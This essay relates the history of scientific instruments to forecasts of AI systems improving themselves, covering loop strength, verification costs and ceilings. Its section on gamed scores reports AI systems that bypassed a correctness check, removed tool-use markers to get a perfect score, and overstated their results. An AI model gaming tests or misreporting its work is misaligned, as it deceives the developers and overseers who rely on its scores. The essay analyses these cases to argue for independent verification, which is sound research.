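The first thermometer makers had no older instrument to compare theirs with. To test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed to plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trusted. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, yet when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. These figures come from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

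In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed almost no theory. He argued that thermometers of a good type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault adopted air for high temperatures. He still used mercury thermometers to correct for the air in his apparatus's thin connecting tubes, which was reasonable because the correction was small and mercury is reliable enough at low temperatures.

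Regnault's test could show that a thermometer was bad but couldn't prove that one was right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that scientists could always have varied another condition, so they eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*. People start with a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn from it to correct it. The first standard for temperature was human skin. People trusted the first liquid-filled tubes because the liquid rose when their skin felt warm. But lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, so people came to trust the tube more than the hand.

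### N-rays and the early neutrinos

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered N-rays, a new kind of radiation that made a faint glow slightly brighter. He had photographs to support this, but many physicists who repeated the experiments couldn't detect the rays, according to MIT Libraries (2011). These failures didn't settle the matter, because believers could blame the other observers' eyesight.

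The American physicist Robert Wood settled the question when he visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot was working in the dark, using a prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. APS's *September 1904* recounts that Wood secretly removed the prism, and Blondlot kept seeing the same pattern. Wood also asked Blondlot and his assistant to use the rays to work out which way the prism was facing. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue, according to Wood's letter to *Nature*, reprinted in Kook Science's *N ray*. Blondlot's expectations produced the pattern, so it could only disappear if he didn't know what to expect.

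In another famous error, the OPERA collaboration reported in September 2011 that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team put the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. It had spent months looking for a mistake, and it asked other physicists to help. In November it repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos, which made the timing clearer, and got the same result.

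The team got the same answer because it used the same clock and cables. Early in 2012 it found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal was not fully screwed in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A clock that ran slightly fast had hidden part of the error. The team confirmed the delay by comparing its records of cosmic-ray particles with a neighbouring detector's records of the same particles. Another experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam with its own equipment and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within its margin of error.

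Repeating the OPERA measurement reduced the random error but didn't fix the faulty cable. Physicists needed a different detector to be sure of the result, much as Skaer needed a different microscope.

### Scores that AI systems have gamed

Some results in AI research can be checked at least as firmly as any in physics. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Speedups can be checked nearly as firmly, because anyone can run the old and new versions of a program on the same chip.

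Even running time is a firm check only if the program still gives the right answers. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some common operations on AI chips run 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users ran the code and soon found that one of the programs was slower than the original. Sakana then explained that its system had found a flaw in the testing code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in some cases.

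The Darwin Gödel Machine, another 2025 system, rewrites the code of an AI agent. Its developers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools by checking the records for markers that real tool use leaves. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. This failure is more worrying than a loose cable, which happens by accident, because the search for a higher score led the system to the weakness in the test.

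*Reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, is common. In the eight-day run in which Weco's agent rewrote another agent's code, the developers used hidden tasks to decide which changes to accept. 虎嗅网 reports that on a separate group of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. Self-improvement can therefore reduce reward hacking as a side effect, but 32% is still far too high to accept the system's scores without checking. Models also sometimes overstate their results in their write-ups.

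A system can also fit a test without cheating, by picking up habits that help only on its practice tasks. A method called RRSI tries to prevent this by limiting how much can change in one step, rejecting edits that look specific to the test, and removing edits that are no longer worth keeping. Its developers reported gains of up to 6.0 percentage points on the practice tasks and up to 4.3 points on five other benchmarks. This is the right kind of evidence because most of the gain carried over to tasks that played no part in the selection.

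*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey article, lists independent validation among the field's central constraints. According to the survey, systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Where self-improvement loops have worked

If automatic checks are this important, self-improving systems should be most common where such checks exist. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a survey of 45 recent systems. In 69% of them, the loop relied on something a machine can check, such as a test program, an answer key or a numerical target.

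They also counted self-improvement loops in 22 subjects and sorted these by how people check practical work in each:

1. running a program or matching an exact answer
2. running a simulation
3. reproducing a published result
4. carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument
5. asking experts, with no agreed right answer

Of 55 loops, 53 were in subjects on the first three levels. The number of loops grew from 22 to 55 in August 2026, but none of the new ones were above level 2. Economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy are on level 5. Models score between about 68% and 81% on knowledge tests in these five subjects, similar to their scores in subjects where loops already work. Yet the only loop in the five is a narrow one for classifying legal charges.

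One weakness of this evidence is that Tan and colleagues, who are promoting their own system, assigned the levels themselves. AI researchers also know more about programming than about history, and can sell programming tools more easily, so ease of checking isn't the only possible explanation for the pattern. Still, only one of the 55 loops is on level 4, where every scientific instrument belongs. AI has a speed advantage in checking software, but it loses much of that advantage when someone has to build a device and measure what it does.

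### How narrow capabilities could accelerate alone

The uneven distribution of checks could also make AI progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help AI improve algorithms *narrow capabilities*, and those that raise output in the wider economy *broad capabilities*. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so only they count towards the loop strength. A company could therefore have self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms without a similar acceleration in medicine or management.

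Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves them. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, so growth in algorithmic efficiency keeps speeding up. Suppose the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency also falls by 0.3% for every 1% rise in efficiency, perhaps because good training data is scarce outside programming and mathematics. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the loop strength minus this decline is above one, and here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. They keep improving, but their growth rate falls by about 7% with every doubling of efficiency.

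The numbers are only illustrative, but Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to cover tasks that are easy to verify, including AI research and much of mathematics and programming. It might then spread to other tasks. For example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

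A benchmark index can't easily distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration, because its tasks need gradable answers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled depends on such an index, so it is better evidence of narrow than of broad progress.

AI systems already score lower on tests of practical work than on tests of knowledge. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 38.8% to over 90% in about two years, while experts with doctorates score 65% to 74%. But when Tan and colleagues paired knowledge tests with practical tests in six fields, the best practical scores were 35 to 83 points lower. Only one pair compared the same system on both tests, and some of the scores are old, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the practical score was lower in every pair, so a developer who used only knowledge tests would probably overestimate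 what a model can do in practice.

Narrow acceleration could also stall within AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. But improvements that are easy to check often have limited potential. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can only become twice as fast. The switch to transformers allowed much larger gains, but their full value only became visible in large training runs, which are the most resource-intensive checks in the field.

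### What checking costs

An AI agent can propose a change to itself in seconds, but testing whether it helps can take thousands of times as much computing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reported how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, one self-improvement run used. Proposing and grading the changes took about 15,000 tokens, while running the 100 test cases took about 45 million. Only one run had complete token counts, so the ratio of 3,000 to 1 is a rough guide.

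*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) is a more systematic study of what it calls the *RSI tax*, the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do its tasks. Agents worked through 105 programming tasks and 89 command-line tasks, one after another, and could update themselves between tasks. The underlying models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, stayed the same, and only the instructions, skills or control software around them changed. Three of the self-improvement methods checked candidate changes before adopting them, and this checking made up 74.8% to 93.6% of their tax.

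The comparison also included an agent that never changed and a very simple learner, which kept a note of at most 2,048 tokens, rewrote it after failures, and adopted each new version without testing it.

| Method | Tasks solved (average of four settings) | All tokens used (billions) | Tokens used for checking (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 | 0 |
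| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 1.2 |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 1.6 |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 | 1.7 |

The agent with simple notes did at least as well as the three that checked their changes, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. RRSI barely beat the agent that learned nothing, despite earlier reported gains on unfamiliar benchmarks. The two results don't directly conflict, because RRSI had practised on a fixed set of tasks for the earlier one, whereas here it had to learn while working through a stream of new tasks.

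The differences in cost are large enough to believe, unlike those in accuracy. On one set of 89 tasks, the notes agent beat Meta-Harness by only one task. The command-line tasks were run in only one order, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs repeated runs.

The result also doesn't show that checking is useless, because Meta-Harness and EvoSkill tested each candidate on only two to four recent tasks, which is far too few. For a system that solves about half its tasks, the margin of error on its score is roughly 100/√n percentage points when it is tested on n tasks. That is 50 points with four tasks, 10 points with 100, and 1 point with 10,000. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. These agents may have used a lot of resources on checks that could hardly distinguish good changes from bad ones.

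A loop can do less checking as it looks for improvements. ELITE, a coding agent that 虎嗅网 describes, compares the code of several candidate versions and combines the parts that fit together, without running them on tasks during the search. It raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long. ELITE's developers still needed an ordinary test at the end to know that it had worked.

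### Fast loops need stricter checks

A proof checker can check a proof in minutes, while physicists took about five months to find OPERA's loose cable. Where AI research has checks like proof checkers, its loop can run far faster than the instrument loop ever did, but that speed also makes a given error rate more harmful.

Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 changes, of which ten are real improvements. Its check accepts all ten, but also 5% of the others. The system then adopts about 60 changes, about 50 of them worthless. A system that tries 1,000 changes a week needs an error rate below the 5% that a telescope builder can tolerate when trying three new designs in a decade.

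Testing the 60 changes again on new tasks would leave the ten real improvements and two or three worthless ones. Retesting takes little effort and works well if the errors are random. It fails if a change passed by exploiting the scoring program, because that change will pass every time. OPERA's neutrinos similarly arrived early again when the measurement was repeated in November 2011. To catch such a change, developers need a test with different weaknesses, such as one that other people wrote and that the system has never been able to see or edit.

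AI developers can also use a version of Wood's trick with the prism. They can remove the supposed cause of an improvement and see whether the score falls, as Gundlach and colleagues did with a small modern model. If the score stays up, something else produced the improvement. This check takes at least one more round of testing for each change, so a company in a race has a reason to skip it. If it does, the AI research loop will look faster than it is.

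## What the instrument record still constrains in forecasts of AI research

Nobody has yet run an AI laboratory without human researchers, so any estimate of how fast one would improve is an extrapolation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They define a year of progress as what companies recently achieved in a year with better software and more computing power combined. They treat this as equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, so three years would be equivalent to a thousandfold increase.

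Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company gets no more chips. The results depend mainly on three numbers:

- how much faster software improves straight away (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8)
- the return to research (0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2)
- how far training can improve before it reaches a limit (6 to 16 factors of ten)

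On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects a much longer wait. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, gave 2050 as the date. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2047.

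The history of instruments can't settle which forecast is right, but it suggests four things that a forecaster should provide:

1. a value for the loop strength, because feedback alone doesn't produce acceleration
2. the slowest stage that will remain, because instrument makers often waited decades for one missing part
3. a ceiling and the distance to it, because each type of accelerator eventually levelled off
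4. a separation between gains from the loop and gains from extra people, money or hardware

### A value for the loop strength

Davidson and Houlden give the return to research, r, from which the loop strength follows:

s = 1 + p(1 − 1/r)

Here p is the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to AI labour. Their median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, give a loop strength of 1.05, which is barely above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Each doubling of software would take only about 3% less time than the one before. With p still at 0.3, their range for r gives loop strengths from 0.55 to 1.22.

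The estimate of 1.2 comes from correcting the image-recognition figure of 1.4 several times, much as Eth and Davidson did. The largest upward correction doubles the figure, because better training makes AI systems smarter as well as cheaper. Without that doubling, the calculation would give 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

The headline figures understate the importance of that jump. Suppose software kept improving at the faster pace that full automation first produced, without speeding up or slowing down further. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so it would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of total progress in one year by itself. The last column shows how often that would happen, given a starting speed-up of 2 to 32 times.

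| Progress compressed | Davidson and Houlden's forecast | Same starting speed-up, then a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years into 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years into 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years into 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years into 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the two columns nearly match, so acceleration in some simulations must roughly cancel out slowdown in others. The four-month figures, however, depend on acceleration. The 60% figure is mostly a forecast that full automation would make software research at least six times as fast, and someone could accept that forecast while doubting that the loop would speed itself up.

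The evidence for the initial jump is thin. Five AI researchers in one survey guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. A simple model gives a speed-up of about 15 times for software, by multiplying a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many workers by a factor of 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

Chan and colleagues use returns of 1.2 to 1.9, based on three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would speed up tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. Particle accelerators give a reason to doubt that the return would stay that high, since each type eventually reached a ceiling.

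In interviews, Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But exponential growth means a loop strength of one, where each doubling takes as long as the last. The definition therefore confuses steady exponential growth with growth in which each doubling is quicker than the last. Nearly all of the 25 researchers were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but 16 also expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Those doubts are more useful than the general agreement that AI can improve itself, which is little evidence of how strong the loop is.

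The panel's forecast of 2050 doesn't imply any particular strength for the feedback loop between AI and AI research. AI could reach the milestone that year through steady progress, or through decades of slow progress followed by a sudden burst. People who doubt an intelligence explosion can cite the panel as evidence for a late date, but not for slow acceleration. Researchers can ask forecasters about acceleration directly, as METR (2025) did in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters.

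Even an accurate measurement of today's loop strength would not settle whether growth becomes explosive. Ord shows that this depends on the whole path, and that feedback that is weak at one level of capability can become strong at a higher one. He treats a strength above one as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below as limited evidence against it.

### The slowest remaining stage

The time needed for one cycle varies between AI's feedback loops. Ord estimates that an agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, while developing a better way to train a large model takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology would take decades. The quickest loops are also the most limited. An agent that keeps rewriting its own tools will probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same.

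Ord therefore finds a trajectory with three phases plausible. Growth would speed up as AI takes over from people and the cycles get shorter, continue at a constant, very high rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. Measurements from the first phase could look like the start of unlimited acceleration, even though the slowest stage of the cycle would already determine the rate at which growth would settle.

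In the Davidson and Houlden forecast, the obvious candidate for that stage is training new models. They tested a version in which the time for a training run must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The company uses up one doubling of software on each halving, so if doubling the pace previously took five doublings, it now takes six. The probabilities changed by at most two percentage points. However, this version lets training runs shorten without limit, so it doesn't test the effect of a minimum length.

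These forecasts also assume that the company never pauses for people to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risks. LIGO's history gives reason to doubt this, since committees took years to agree to fund it even though the physics was already clear. A company can decide faster than a government, but the assumption is about how people will behave, so better algorithms don't make it more likely to hold.

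Chan and colleagues name the likely obstacles: ideas that get harder to find, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. They admit there is no direct evidence on how much the slow processes would hold back progress. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 11 mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data.

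In their forecast for 2027, Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as more of the same research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the slow part may be collecting data in other fields. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only AI research, so it provides no evidence about how long this step would take. Tadepalli is right to separate the two milestones but hasn't shown that reaching the second would be slow.

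### A ceiling, and how far away it is

Ernst Abbe could calculate the finest detail a light microscope could show. AI researchers have no such formula, so they estimate the limits of software by comparison with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ calculations, and guess that training the first AI that can automate AI research would take about 10²⁸. By these estimates, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

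Davidson and Houlden add another 4 to 10 factors of ten to their estimate of the distance to the limit, to account for improvements on the brain itself. One of the biggest possible improvements is learning from more data. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if it receives one a second. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable number. If the same rule applied to the brain, a model with a better balance of data and connections could match it with about 30,000 times less computation. But nobody knows whether the rule applies, and they call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty. The largest gain they found on record was a hundredfold improvement in three years.

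Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, also include hardware. They estimate that software could improve by about 13 factors of ten before reaching effective physical limits, and chip technology by 6. The chip figure comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. Building more chips could add another 5 factors of ten with solar power collected on Earth, or 14 with all of the sun's energy.

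Ceilings still matter even with so much room for progress, because instrument makers usually met the limits of a particular technology long before the limits of physics. Light microscopes could not resolve detail finer than about 200 nanometres, and seeing it took a completely different instrument. Ord lists similar possibilities for AI. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program of some other kind, and the available training data may lack the information needed to master some subjects.

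A distant limit on software efficiency can also affect the pace of progress early. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the return to research falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If the return starts at 1.2, it drops to one, where acceleration stops, a sixth of the way to the limit. The median estimate puts the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, so acceleration would stop once training is about 70 times as efficient. Progress would then be only about 30% faster than just after full automation. Most of the improvement would still be ahead, but it would come at a gradually slowing pace.

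The steady decline is an assumption, and they warn that it could be badly wrong in either direction. The return could stay high until software is close to its limit, or collapse much earlier because the next improvements need enormous experiments. Instruments show both patterns. Progress in colliders slowed decades ago, while telescope aperture has kept its average pace through several changes of technology.

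Forecasters also need to specify which quantity has the ceiling. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. That model might still be poor at learning something new from a few examples. The panel avoids this problem because its milestone is a level that human professionals already reach, but for the same reason its forecast doesn't cover how far AI could advance beyond that level.

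### Gains from the loop and gains from spending

Large telescopes began to grow faster after 1950, apparently because institutions and countries pooled their money. Crediting the whole increase to better telescope science would have overestimated the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden avoid this mistake in their simulation by keeping hardware fixed, but it is harder to avoid in their historical data, which come from years when computing power was growing. They try to correct for this by using the computation needed to reach one fixed level of ability. That computation halved every 16 months, compared with nine months on the broader measure, so they reduce the return by almost half. The correction is sensible, but it comes from image recognition and may not be right for today's models.

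The 2027 forecast is more vulnerable because it relies on the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI alone. In their most aggressive forecast in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved to February 2027.

Tadepalli's objection about extra experimental compute applies here too. If this compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI. He also argues that large reported productivity gains have implausible consequences. In the model he uses, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models.

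OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to keep using its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the compute or 40% of the staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress being only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, and OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

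If AI's contribution is much closer to 1.1 than to 1.7, most of the surprise that moved the forecast to 2027 disappears. Lifland and colleagues have other reasons for their dates. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Neither trend separates the effect of better AI from that of more chips, either.

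### Years and researchers

The time instruments took is the part of their record that transfers least to AI research. LIGO's 43 years included pouring concrete and building four-kilometre vacuum tubes. Even among electron instruments, the wait ranged from five years for the first microscope to fifty for the lens corrector. An average of such periods would have no connection to the time needed to test a training method.

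The fixed supply of researchers that helps explain why instrument loops stayed weak doesn't carry over to AI research either. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. Once research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would make this workforce a hundred times as large within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

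More AI researchers would have to share the same chips, however. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers in one set of interviews thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If that is right, researchers can adapt to a shortage surprisingly well, but in a workforce a thousand times as large, each researcher would have only a thousandth of the computing power. The loop strength of instruments is therefore a poor estimate for fully automated research, but forecasters still need to look for the next shortage.

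### How much a few cases can prove

Four centuries have passed without a runaway instrument, but the number of independent cases is small. Telescopes and microscopes both depended on advances in glassmaking, and almost every modern instrument depends on computers. The number of independent cases affects the forecast because, under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in n similar cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n+2). That chance is about 8% with ten independent kinds of instrument and about 2% with fifty.

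Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI research can run away as if it can't would raise the 8% to 48% and the 2% to 16%. A short record can therefore provide a starting point, but moderately strong evidence about AI itself should outweigh it. Laplace's rule also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, which is the point in dispute.

The record is biased too, because historians mostly write about instruments that worked. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders had detected gravitational waves. Other groups could not reproduce his results, and detectors of this type never produced a confirmed detection. Leaving out such failures makes instrument loops look stronger than they were. Stories about delay have the opposite effect, and people tell LIGO's story partly because it took so long. Neither bias is likely to hide a runaway instrument, which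 would have been hard to miss, but both make it hard to estimate what is typical.

The choice of examples also makes instruments look steadier than they are. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001, when it was about $95 million. The cost fell to roughly $7 million by late 2007, then to under $8,000 by early 2012 as laboratories adopted a new generation of machines. Measured in halvings per year, it fell nearly four times as fast in the second period as in the first. So even instruments have sometimes made more than three years of their usual progress in one year. The surge came mainly from a change of technology and then faded, so it is a better precedent for Davidson and Houlden's initial jump than for self-sustaining acceleration.

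### Hanson and Yudkowsky on using history

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how far history can guide forecasts of AI. Hanson favoured the *outside view*, predicting a case from what happened in similar cases. He argued that people can easily invent a theory of why the next case will be different, and that an unprecedented event offers few chances to test the theory beforehand.

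One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart's team in California, which deliberately tried to create this kind of loop in the 1960s. The team developed the computer mouse and early forms of linked text and shared editing. Engelbart wanted the team to use its tools to build better tools, which would help it build still better ones. The inventions changed computing, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thinks most progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so a single project is unlikely to outpace everyone else by improving itself.

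Hanson still thought growth could accelerate sharply. He divided economic history into hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years. Another change of similar size might make the economy double in weeks. The same method therefore predicts steady progress when AI is compared with telescopes but enormous acceleration when it is compared with the industrial revolution. Hanson expected that acceleration to be spread across the economy instead of concentrated in one laboratory.

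Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the same process produces both the old cases and the new one. Engelbart's tools left the most important part of his team, the human brain, almost unchanged. Chips got faster, but the engineers who designed them still thought at the same speed. AI that designs better AI would change the part that does the thinking, so a record made by human thinkers would no longer be a reliable guide. Forethought quotes a 2013 work in which Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

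Ord describes an extreme version of this idea, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed took two years. The second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. The example shows how much progress could speed up if the researchers ran on the machines they improve. But this kind of argument can leave out practical limits. Faster chips have required ever more research and money, and factories need time to make each new generation.

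Yudkowsky has the better argument about the supply of researchers, because a workforce that grows with the technology is new. But we can't infer the size of the effect from its novelty, and a range from seconds to years is too wide to be a useful forecast. Hanson's emphasis on many small innovations also fits AI imperfectly. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes accounted for most of the progress in algorithms, although both needed growing computing power to have their full effect.

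Recent forecasts give some evidence about which habits work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the past 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Progress outpaced experts' expectations again while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was still open. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with more than seven months left, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

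These errors are a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. They are weaker evidence for an accelerating loop, because companies were also buying far more chips during those 18 months, and that alone can make progress faster than forecast.
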